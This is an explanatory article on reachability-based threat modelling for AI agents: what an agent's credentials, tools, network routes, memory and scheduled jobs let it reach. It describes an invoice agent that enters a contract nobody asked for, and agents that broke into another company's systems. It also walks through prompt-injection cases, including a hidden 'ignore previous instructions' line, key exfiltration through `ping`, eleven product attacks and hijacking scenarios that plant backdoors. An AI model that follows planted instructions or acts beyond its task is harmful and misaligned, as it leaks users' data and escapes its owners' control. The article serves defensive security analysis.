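# Reachability analysis of AI agent deployments: threat models built from what an agent can reach

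## What reachability analysis of an agent means

Reachability analysis of an AI agent is a method of threat modelling that starts from the agent's connections. An analyst examines the agent's network routes, its passwords and keys, and the programs it can call to work out what data the agent could read, what it could change and where it could send information. The analyst makes no assumption about whether the model inside the agent is well or badly behaved. Most safety assessments of AI models start instead from what the model knows, how skilled it is and how it tends to act. Reachability analysis can be used instead of such an assessment or alongside it.

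### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, which has no other effect until another program acts on it. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop. A tool is any operation the model can request, such as reading a file or sending an email. A program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then picks the next operation. *Agentao* (2026), a paper on software for running agents, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their side effects, which may include modifying files, running commands, working with other agents and calling APIs (the interfaces through which programs use one another).

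In a hypothetical but ordinary deployment, a company's support agent can read 40,000 customer cases, fetch any web page, append to a shared notes file, and put replies to customers in an outbox. A person approves the replies before they go out. Every night, a scheduled job copies the notes to a partner company.

This agent's model uses four tools through a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, receives its request to open a case, runs the request and returns the result. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security chiefs, says that isolation comes from the environment where the agent runs (a laptop, a server, a container) and the controls around it, and that a harness alone guarantees neither isolation nor a sandbox.

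The case database responds to the agent because the agent, or the harness on its behalf, presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves the requester's identity to another system. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) lists what an application containing an agent may hold, including a payment key, a mailbox, a token for the customer-records system and credentials for the company's infrastructure. A credential gives the agent access to a system but doesn't specify which actions the company wanted it to take there, and much of the OpenAI guide is about that gap.

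Developers do not always fix the set of tools in advance. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call tools on servers, a server describes its tools in plain language and the agent chooses among them based on those descriptions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a malicious server can therefore describe a harmless tool and supply a harmful one. It also argues that the exposed surface grows with the product, rather than the sum, of what developers add to a model (tools, memory, credentials, files, links to other agents). Whether or not the growth is literally multiplicative, an agent that has both a tool for reading sensitive records and a tool for sending messages outside the company can disclose those records, which it could not do with either tool alone.

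A threat model, finally, is an account of what could go wrong with a system, who or what might cause it, and which controls stand in the way. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an attacker along four dimensions:

- position, from an outsider who can only plant content to someone able to tamper with a component before it reaches the company;
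- knowledge of the system's insides;
- goal, which may be to extract data, alter the agent's behaviour or disrupt its work;
- persistence, from a single interaction to a long campaign.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* assumes a rather weak attacker on the first of these. The attacker can write the web page, email or support ticket that the agent will read, but controls no code and cannot alter the tools or the rules. An attacker who can only write support tickets would usually need a flaw in conventional software to get any further, whereas with an agent the ticket itself may be enough.

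### Why the next action is hard to predict

The reason is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in material the agent reads as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may follow that line even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

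Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers were able to fix. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can pass a stranger's input through a channel that the engine will never interpret as a command. David C argues that language models make no such distinction, so the same kind of fix isn't possible. A model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both the recruiter's request and the candidate's hidden line. Developers can mark which passages are data and train the model to give them less weight, which makes it less likely to obey instructions in those passages but doesn't create a boundary between commands and data.

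An agent's next action depends on everything it has read, including what strangers wrote. An engineer can find out what a conventional payment program might do next by reading its rules. To do the same for an agent, the engineer would need to know every document the agent will read and how the model will respond to each, and nobody knows this.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Gray Swan AI and Meta, reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later models are still vulnerable, according to OpenAI figures from August 2026 reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Direct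 attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Attacks hidden in content that a tool returned succeeded against the three GPT-5.6 models 2.94% to 3.77% of the time.

These are rates per attempt in tests designed to provoke failure, so they do not measure the chance of a breach at any particular company. Even a low rate adds up, because an attacker can try again. At 0.5% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That figure is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and a company that watches its logs may notice the early ones. OpenAI has conceded, in a post that VentureBeat quotes, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved.'"

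An agent can also surprise its owners without an attacker's involvement, by misreading a task or by pursuing it in a way that nobody thought to forbid.

### Two questions about one deployment

Someone responsible for the support agent can ask how likely the model is to follow an instruction hidden in a customer's message, and whether it has the skill to carry it out effectively. They can also set those questions aside and ask what the agent could reach if the model did follow the instruction.

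AI developers publish a good deal on the first question. OpenAI wrote in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model, "with the right tools and access", can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for its willingness to help with malicious coding and influence operations, and for its resistance to prompt injection. Such findings give every customer some information about the model, but not about what the agent can touch in that customer's own systems. Only someone who knows the deployment can say what tools and access the agent has there.

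The answer to the second question depends on the deployment. Two companies can run the same model and give it access to entirely different things. If one of them switches to a newer model and changes nothing else, the credentials and network routes stay the same, although a more skilled model may exploit connections that the old one never did.

David C's rule is that once a system calls tools based on a model's output, the impact of a prompt injection is the worst that could happen if the attacker had those tools directly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, bases its threat model on a similar idea. It treats the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats any program it runs, and assumes nothing about its behaviour. The security argument is meant to hold whichever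 model is installed, and whether a forbidden action comes from an outsider's manipulation, a mistake or a misaligned objective. The paper accepts that a well-behaved model reduces how much the other defences have to do. It also accepts that enforcing a policy perfectly doesn't help if the policy fails to capture what people wanted.

One of their case studies shows how the same incident looks from each side. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run commands on a developer's machine, and it asked for human approval before many of the commands that might send data to unknown places. It did not ask before running `ping`, which checks whether another machine responds. An instruction hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and put them in the address that `ping` would contact. The machine looks up an address before contacting it, and this lookup sent the keys to a server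 the attacker controlled. A model more resistant to injection might have ignored the instruction. Requiring approval for `ping` would have let a person block the command whatever the instruction said, provided they noticed what was in the address.

### Three measures of reach

OpenAI's guide names three quantities that an analyst can estimate for any deployment. The *reachable surface* is the data and systems the agent can access, the actions it can take, and the places it can send information. The *effective blast radius* is the harm that is still possible with the enforced controls in place. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious result the agent can cause before someone or something independent of it has to make a further decision.

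The reachable surface is an inventory, and someone could in principle complete it without judging what is dangerous. Assessing blast radius requires judging the possible harm and which controls actually hold. An instruction telling the model to leave certain records alone would count for little in that assessment, since OpenAI regards instructions as guidance and relies on independent controls for containment. To find the maximum completed effect, an analyst looks for the last point at which a person or system other than the agent could still block the action. The three can differ for the same deployment. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each message. The approval limits what the agent can send by that route, but it does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or prevent disclosure by another route that the company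 permits.

The guide's main example involves no attacker. A company's agent, which processes approved invoices, discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. This would interrupt the agent's work, so it tries to renew the subscription. The vendor may be on the permitted list and the amount within the limit, so every component allows the payment. But a renewal is a new contract with legal consequences, and nobody asked the agent to enter into contracts. OpenAI compares the agent with an employee, who would recognise a new commitment and refer it to a manager, and with conventional software, which would stop because the case fell outside its rules. The agent may instead infer that renewing the subscription helps it complete its task.

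By OpenAI's measures, the payment system is within this agent's reachable surface. The spending limit reduces the blast radius in money but not the legal commitment, so the maximum completed effect includes a binding contract until the company requires separate approval for new commitments. The case also shows a limit of reachability analysis, because an inventory of what the agent can reach would show that it could pay this vendor but not that this payment was outside its task. That depends on what the task was, so OpenAI treats the task's scope as the deciding point.

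### Permission and authority

The question of what a program can reach is much older than language models. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, represented access as a matrix, with a row for each context in which a program runs, a column for each thing that needs protecting, and the permitted operations in the cells. He observed that the reasons for guarding against other users apply just as strongly to programs. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles, including least privilege, which holds that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They also asked a question that one cannot settle by looking at a single cell of the matrix: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" One has to check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether he may change who has access,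 then whether he may change who may make that change, and so on. Network engineers later asked the same question about firewalls and routers, tracing which machines could send traffic to which. Attack-graph analysis added known software flaws to find chains of steps from an intruder's first foothold to a target. *AgentXploit* (2026) applies the idea to agents, defining an attack path as a feasible chain from a value the attacker controls to a sensitive operation such as changing a file or running a command.

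Such a chain adds to the matrix the distinction between permission and authority. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) illustrates it with two programs, Alice and Bob, and a system file. Alice has permission to read the file and to talk to Bob, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob has no permission to read the file, but he can learn whatever it contains, so he has the authority to read it. Permission covers what a program may do directly, while authority covers everything it can bring about, directly or through others. Authority therefore depends on how those others behave as well as on what the system permits.

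Nobody can predict in general what every program will do. An analyst can instead assume that each program might do anything its permissions allow, and then trace the connections. Miller and Shapiro describe the result as a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Bob cannot read the file by any legitimate means if no chain of permitted steps joins him to it, but he might be able to if one exists. They thought earlier theorists had relied on this assumption too heavily, because it treats every program as hostile, even those meant to restrict access, and so produces a "maybe" where reading the code would justify a "no".

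The assumption is reasonable for a model that a stranger's text can redirect, but needlessly pessimistic for a scheduled job whose code anyone in the company can read. The support agent's authority depends on both the model and the job, since the nightly job can pass the partner company whatever the agent has written in the notes.

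## Deciding whether to start from the agent's reach or from the model

An analyst with one week to assess the support agent could spend it attacking the model with hidden instructions, or working out what the agent's credentials give it access to. The argument for starting with the credentials is that nobody can guarantee how a model will behave under attack, but people can state what an agent has access to and check that the statement is true. An analysis of reach therefore gives an upper limit on the harm the agent can do through its tools, and that limit still applies when the company changes models. A test of the model gives only an estimate, which holds for the attackers who took part and the model they attacked.

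*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the position paper that treats the model as an untrusted component, defends each of these claims in some form, but they do not all hold equally well. The argument also covers only harm done through tools, and much of the harm people worry about from AI does not require them.

### How models hold up under attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences that work on or around the model. Some add wording to the prompt, some train the model on past attacks, some use a second model to screen inputs or outputs, and some rely on a hidden check that is supposedly unknown to the attacker. Several defend against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its rules, rather than against prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often using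 a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted the attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 people. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences. Against one specially trained model, 96% of the adaptive attacks succeeded, compared with 2% of those on a fixed list.

These attackers had plenty of computing power, and in some tests they knew how the defence worked. Security researchers normally assume such attackers, because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once someone learns how it works. Nasr and colleagues still consider screening models somewhat useful because they stop careless attackers. Their main complaint is that tests can show a defence is broken but cannot prove it sound, however many attacks fail.

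Some models have since become much harder to hijack. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained a model to attack other models and used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. The attacker took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent OpenAI production model. When the researchers reran scenarios from the public hijacking competition, the automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for that competition, once the researchers had corrected one grading mistake. On attacks and tasks held out of training, its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The researchers describe robustness as far from solved, but they also note that their rerun left out the safeguards OpenAI runs around the model, so a real attacker would do worse.

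*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, November 2026) shows how much such results depend on the attacker. The researchers built 100 scenarios in which the planted text contains a request for a harmless but irrelevant action. For instance, an agent booking a tutoring session might find a request to log somebody's vital signs. Sixteen attacking agents worked on each scenario and shared notes, with up to 320 attempts among them. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, resisted in 66 of the 100 scenarios. The next best model resisted in 10, and three models with downloadable weights resisted in one each.

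The attackers in those figures also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When older Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, with a limit of 150 attempts, it resisted in every scenario. With the same limit and the stronger attacker, it resisted in 87 scenarios. A company that had tested its agent against the older attackers would have seen a perfect score and might have stopped testing.

Kurakin and colleagues deliberately requested harmless actions, to test whether a model follows a stranger's instructions separately from whether it recognises danger. A model might resist an openly harmful request more often. The researchers also switched off the defences outside the Gemini models for these tests, and tested no model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The results don't measure how often a hijacking would succeed against a complete product.

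*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested nine defence set-ups, comparing defences inside the model with one outside it. An automated attacker refined its attempts over hundreds of rounds, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the attacker was trying to extract secrets that the researchers had planted, and checking for a known secret is probably the easiest task for a filter. The result wouldn't apply to a filter that had to catch a paraphrase of a customer's medical complaint.

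### The objection that robust models are enough

A reader of OpenAI's results might fairly ask why a company needs any other defence if the next model resists nearly every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts part of this objection. Model-level defences can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks, and controls outside the model take engineering time, slow the agent down and sometimes stop it doing useful work.

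The paper gives two reasons in reply. The first is that instructions in ordinary language depend on context, so a company that leaves authorisation to the model relies on how the model interprets them. The second is that a model's behaviour is fragile. It can differ between two runs of the same task, and even a model that always gives the same answer to the same input may take a forbidden action when an attacker changes the input. A reference monitor checks every requested action against a policy before it happens, and its decisions do not depend on the model. Adding a second model as a guard helps less than one might hope, because attackers can prepare one input for each model and combine them.

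The point about fragility is the stronger of the two, and tests by Nasr, Kurakin and their colleagues support it. The point about ambiguous instructions applies to policies too, because somebody has to write them.

So the first premise holds if "guarantee" is read strictly, but the model's behaviour still matters. In the public competition, attempts succeeded 17 times as often against the least resistant model as against the most resistant. That difference is relevant to a company choosing between those two models, whatever it decides about credentials.

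### Stating and checking access

Explicit access rules have three practical advantages, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. People can explain a decision by pointing to the rule behind it. Engineers can check the rules, and the software that enforces them, against a specification instead of trying known attacks one at a time. And as long as the enforcement works, narrowing the set of permitted actions never allows something the old rules excluded, while further training of a model offers no such assurance.

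Safety engineers also prefer to study a system in place, because the safeguards it needs depend on where it is used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for work on a model's general skills and "downstream" for the traditional practice of assessing a product where people will use it. The same humanoid robot needs a limit on its force in a care home, where it touches frail people, and a reliable off switch in a factory, where the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff.

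They also describe an attempt to assess a flat electric motor before anyone knew which car it would go into. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors at the rear only. Covering every arrangement was more complicated than analysing an actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, but the company that runs the support agent has only one arrangement to examine. The company can also see its own design, which a downstream analysis requires, but much less of how its supplier built the model.

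Stating the right rules is harder than checking the existing ones. Android can fix an app's permissions when the user installs it, because the app does a fixed set of things. An agent's task is given in ordinary language and may change halfway through, which changes the access the agent needs. A policy engine cannot enforce a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" until someone has defined "sensitive" for that company and task.

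A rule about purpose is also hard to place. An operating system can detect which program opens which file but not why, and an agent turns a broad request directly into low-level commands, with no layer in between where such a rule could be applied. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating people's intentions into verifiable rules as an open research problem.

Any guarantee also depends on every part of the trusted computing base working correctly, which here includes the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor. A skilled agent may find a flaw in one of them and open a path that nobody listed, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

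### Access as a ceiling on harm

The premise that harm through tools can't exceed access is false if "access" means permission, as the support agent's notes and the nightly job show, but true almost by definition if it means authority. In the second case, the analyst still has to find out how far the authority extends, which can't be read off a list of credentials.

Eleven attacks on real products give some idea of how much a list of credentials would miss. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sorts them by the security principles each one violated. The two principles that matter most here are least privilege and information-flow control, which concerns where data may go once the agent has it.

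| Attack | What happened | Does the paper find a least-privilege failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | A hidden prompt made the assistant put private data in a link, which the user clicked | Yes |
| Devin, exposed ports | The agent opened its file system to the internet | Yes |
| ChatGPT memory ("SpAIware") | Planted memories sent later conversations to an outside server | In the text, but not in the table |
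| Amp | The agent edited its own settings file, which let unauthorised code run | No |
| DeepSeek | A script from an uploaded file ran in the user's browser and stole a login token | No |
| Terminal DiLLMa | The agent's output contained control codes that the terminal obeyed | No |
| ChatGPT Operator | The agent copied personal details from a logged-in site to an attacker's page | No |
| Devin, secret leaks | The agent sent out secrets through its command line or browser | Yes |
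| Cursor | A malicious ticket led the agent to leak secrets from a code repository | Yes |
| Claude Code | The agent leaked keys through `ping`, which needed no approval | Yes |
| AI ClickFix | The agent pasted a command from a web page into a terminal and ran it | Yes |

The paper's table marks least privilege for six of the eleven attacks. Its text adds a seventh, the attack on ChatGPT's memory, because the app could contact any server even when the user's request didn't call for it. The table and the text both list an information-flow failure for all eleven.

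In the remaining four attacks, according to the paper, unnecessary access was not the problem. In the ChatGPT Operator case, the user had asked the agent to look into an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and was logged in to another site. A browsing agent is meant to visit pages and copy text. The harm came from a connection between the logged-in site and the attacker's page. Someone reading an inventory of the agent's access could approve both entries without noticing that connection. An analysis of reach therefore has to trace such connections as well as list what the agent can access.

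Eleven cases can't show how common either failure is. Ten of them come from one security researcher's blog, Embrace the Red, which is also listed among the paper's author affiliations. People write up attacks in which something leaked or ran, so it is not very surprising that all eleven violate the information-flow principle. Deciding which principles an attack violated is also partly a matter of judgement. For Cursor, the text names two principles that the table leaves blank. Naming a violated principle doesn't show that a fix existed, since the paper describes several of the necessary controls as unsolved problems.

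An upper bound on the harm an agent could do can also be too high to help with a decision. For example, an assistant with full control of a mailbox could delete every message in it. The mailbox's owner knows this before any analysis begins. Whether to use the assistant depends on how likely it is to delete the messages, and judging that requires evidence about the model.

### Harm that needs no tool

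A reachability analysis will find almost nothing in a chatbot with no tools. A diagram of the deployment would show one outgoing link, from the model to the person who reads its answers. Dangerous knowledge, persuasion and illegal content all pass through that link. The analyst can include the person in the diagram, but not everything they might do next.

Developers assess most of these risks by the model's skills. McDermid and colleagues summarise two companies' frameworks as they stood in January 2025. Google DeepMind had set thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI listed cybersecurity, autonomy, weapons of mass destruction and persuasion, by which it meant convincing people to change their beliefs or act on what the model wrote. Developers can apply such thresholds without knowing a customer's network.

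Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's testing of the model before release, is an example of this kind of analysis. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons. CB-2 covers whether the model could replace the extremely specialised experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to design and deploy a new one. CB-2 describes a full threat model, with an attacker, a goal and an obstacle that the model might remove. It doesn't include the agent's credentials, because the laboratory and the materials belong to the attacker.

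Earlier in 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as reaching CB-1 but judged that it fell short of CB-2. It called the CB-2 conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without its safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* (2026), an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that the September decision rested mostly on human testing. Experts and non-experts had tried to get useful help from the model, which fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May. Relying on human testing is a weakness of starting from the model, because informed people may disagree about whether a model's advice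 could replace a specialist's, whereas an engineer can test directly whether a credential opens a database.

A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measures the effect of such advice more directly. Among 153 novices working in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The result is reassuring about beginners using those models, though a trial of this size could miss a modest effect. It doesn't settle Anthropic's concern, which is about well-resourced teams and a much newer model.

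### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. Each company that downloads the model can analyse what its own agent can reach, but the developer can't do this for every deployment. A criminal who runs the model chooses its tools and can leave out the reference monitor. The developer's main opportunity to limit harm is before release, when it can still decide what the model learns and whether to release it.

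By contrast, a company that uses a downloadable model in its own agent has more reason than most to rely on limits outside the model, because the three downloadable models that Kurakin and colleagues tested each failed in 99 of 100 scenarios.

### Harm inside the agent's task

Some harmful acts use only access that a company meant to grant. The public hijacking competition organised by He, Zharmagambetov and others centred on such acts. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted message tells the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In another, a coding agent that should fix a bug adds a backdoor to the program instead.

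Neither agent would be useful without its access. As with the invoice agent's subscription renewal, a list of what each agent can reach would not show which uses of that access fall outside its task. In most of the scenarios, the attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer, so a user who read only that answer would not have noticed the attack.

A series of individually harmless steps can cause the same difficulty. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of an agent that lists the files in a folder, encrypts them and deletes the originals. Each step is routine for a system administrator, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. A company can write rules about sequences of actions or require a person to approve some edits. If it has done neither, only the model's judgement can stop the agent from using its permissions to cause harm.

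### Whether safety belongs to the model

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is the best-known statement of the view that safety depends on context. Its central example is a phishing email whose text is an ordinary message about a deadline, with a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which is never in the model's input. To be sure that a model wrote no phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails.

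They extend the argument to disinformation, because a propagandist can add misleading context after a model has summarised true news stories. They also apply it to biology, where most of a would-be attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work. They would therefore put most defences where the output arrives, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They would keep adversarial testing of models mainly as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

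Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports reachability analysis less than its title suggests. They write mainly about people who misuse a model, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, which are most of what reachability analysis covers. The context they have in mind is also often in systems that someone else runs. For example, a company that runs an email-writing agent cannot inspect the recipient's spam filter.

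They concede two exceptions. One is sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse requests for them. The other is copyrighted text that a model has memorised and repeats. They originally also listed intimate images of adults made without consent, but withdrew that example in a note because a model can't tell whether the person pictured consented. The only sure way to refuse these images is to refuse all intimate images. They accept in the same note that many developers do this and that the trade-off is worth making.

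The concession in the note goes further than the two exceptions. It allows a developer to intervene on the model even when the model lacks the context, as long as refusing the whole category does little harm to users. Most users lose little if a model refuses all nude images, but refusing all emails would make the product useless. Biology is somewhere between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering to be safe, but Anthropic has since tried something less drastic. It released one model in two forms and blocks certain biology and cybersecurity tasks in Claude Fable 5.1, the form for general use. How much legitimate research those blocks prevent is a separate question.

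O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. He thinks that deciding between them takes skill and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that training or testing models is useless, so the two sides disagree mainly about how many exceptions there are. The growth in models' skills since 2024 favours O'Keefe. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, they could cite an assessment that releasing a model's weights added little cybersecurity risk from the automated search for software flaws. That assessment is not reliable for a model with the hacking skills that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra.

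*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, a position paper from February 2026, goes further than O'Keefe and recommends controlling capability, meaning what a model is able to do, at every level. It recommends that developers combine controls on the training data, on the model itself, and on inputs, outputs and actions after release, because each fails in its own way when used alone.

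### Matching the analysis to the harm

A company about to give an agent credentials does better to start from what the agent can reach, because it can withdraw a credential the same day but usually can't retrain the model. A developer about to release a model does better to start from the model, since it controls the training and doesn't know where the model will run. Most deployments with tools eventually need both analyses, because each covers harms that the other misses.

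| Kind of harm | What an analysis of reach can see | What an analysis of the model can see |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends private data to an outsider | Whether a path exists, and which data could take it | How often the model follows a planted instruction |
| The agent deletes or corrupts records | Which records it could change | How often it makes such a mistake or gives way to an attacker |
| The agent does something harmful that looks like its task | Only that the action is possible | How well the model tells that action from the right one |
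| The agent opens a path that nobody granted | Weak points, if the analyst includes them | Whether the model has the skill to use them |
| A user obtains dangerous knowledge | Almost nothing beyond the link to the user | What the model knows, and how much it helps people of different skill |
| The model persuades someone to act against their interests | Who reads the output | How persuasive the model is with test audiences |
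| The model produces content that is illegal in itself | Where the content could go | Whether the model will produce it |
| A user turns innocent text to a bad purpose, as in phishing | Little, unless the agent also sends the text | Little, because the purpose is outside the model's view |
| Strangers misuse downloaded weights | Nothing about deployments that the analyst can't inspect | The model's skills before release |

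## Listing what the agent can reach

An inventory of an agent's reach covers eight categories: network destinations, credentials, tools, files and environment variables, memory, other agents, scheduled jobs, and people who act on the agent's output. This order makes sense because network rules and credentials limit what the tools can do, while the other agents, jobs and people at the end can extend the agent's influence to systems it never contacts directly.

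For each entry, the analyst writes down what the agent can do there and how they know. The best evidence comes from whatever enforces the limit, such as a firewall rule or an access policy. A document that describes the limit is weaker evidence because it may be out of date. If the analyst can't find out, the entry should be "unknown". Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, built the same rule into a program that works out an agent's reach from its source code. The program labels code it can't interpret "unknown" rather than "safe".

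### Network destinations and credentials

The firewall or outbound proxy where the agent runs determines which addresses the agent can contact. A list of approved websites in the agent's instructions is misleading, since the model may ignore it. The support agent can fetch any web page, so its entry here is "the whole web". Analysts should check DNS lookups separately, because a rule that blocks web traffic may still allow them. The `ping` attack on Claude Code sent out keys through DNS lookups.

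Even the firewall rule may not show what the agent can reach when a tool runs on someone else's computer. If the support agent fetches pages through a remote MCP server, the company's firewall controls only the connection to that server. The server's own network determines which pages it can fetch.

A cloud account's access policy shows what the account can do, including any rights it inherits from groups. A token's scope is the set of operations that the issuing service will accept from whoever presents the token. The analyst needs to check both, because a token with a broad scope may belong to an account with few rights. A credential's name is a poor guide to its access, because somebody may have called an account `support-readonly` and given it write access a year later.

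The agent may not hold some of the credentials that matter. An MCP server often acts on a user's account at another service through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one program to use their account elsewhere without giving it their password. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 OAuth servers it tested. The other service can identify only the MCP server, not the agent behind the request (Huang, Dai et al., 2026, *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*). A search of the company's password store would miss these credentials, so the analyst has to find out which accounts people have connected to each server.

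### Tools and their arguments

Finding the list of tools can take some searching. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 applications that use MCP servers. Most (85.2%) kept their list of servers in a file, but the file had no standard name. One application, ChatMCP, keeps the list in a file on desktops and phones but in browser storage on the web. In 77.2% of the applications, someone could switch servers or tools on and off, so an installed tool may not be available to the agent. Only 37.2% made a tool call wait for a person's approval.

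A tool's source code determines what the tool does. The tool's description is free text that the server supplies and the protocol doesn't validate, as Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems. The declared arguments may not show what the tool can reach, because an argument of type "text" could hold any web address, file path or database command unless the code restricts it. For example, the support agent's tool for opening a case takes a case number. If the code accepts any number, the tool can reach all 40,000 cases, not just the one the agent is working on.

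Huang and colleagues classify tools by the resource they ultimately affect, however many layers of software lie in between. Their categories work well as a checklist:

- running commands, managing processes or setting timers on the host computer;
- reading or changing stored data, including configuration files, logs and source code;
- using the network, including sessions in which the user is already logged in;
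- operating devices, such as a microphone, a camera, the screen or a simulated keyboard.

Some tools are so general that listing their actions would not be useful. They are also becoming more common, according to *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a census of 177,436 MCP tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein sorts tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months, mainly because of general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer.

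Stein measured use by downloads, with figures for 3,854 servers, and couldn't observe whether anyone called the tools after downloading them. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads, so the trend mostly describes coding agents. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, although some could move money.

The entry for a browser tool has to include every site where that browser is logged in. Stein gives the example of Google Drive, which ChatGPT can reach through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with an access token. If a company removes the Drive tool but leaves the browser logged in, the agent can still reach Drive through the browser.

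### Files, memory and whoever acts next

The agent's operating-system account and the folders available inside its container determine which files it can open. People tend to list the project folder instead, because they expect the agent to work there. Local MCP servers need the same check because, according to *Don’t believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), they typically run with broad privileges and little isolation.

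Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and developers often put keys in them. The analyst should look at the environment of the running program, because the settings file in the code repository may not include variables added by the system that deploys the agent.

For memory and other shared storage, the analyst needs the storage system's access rules and the code of each program that uses it. A label such as "agent notes" doesn't show who else reads the notes. Santra and colleagues illustrate the danger with two tools that share a store. One fetches news and leaves its access key in the store. The other synchronises the user's preferences by sending the whole store, including the key, to an outside service. An inventory that listed the tools but not the store would not reveal this leak.

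Any other agent that the support agent can send requests to needs its own inventory. If the support agent can ask a billing agent for a refund, refunds belong on the support agent's list too. The billing agent's credentials and the rules about whose requests it accepts are better evidence of what it could do than its job description, which is as unreliable as a tool's.

Scheduled jobs are easy to miss because they don't appear among the agent's tools. The nightly job that copies the support agent's notes to a partner company is listed in the scheduler's configuration. The analyst also needs the job's code and the account it runs under.

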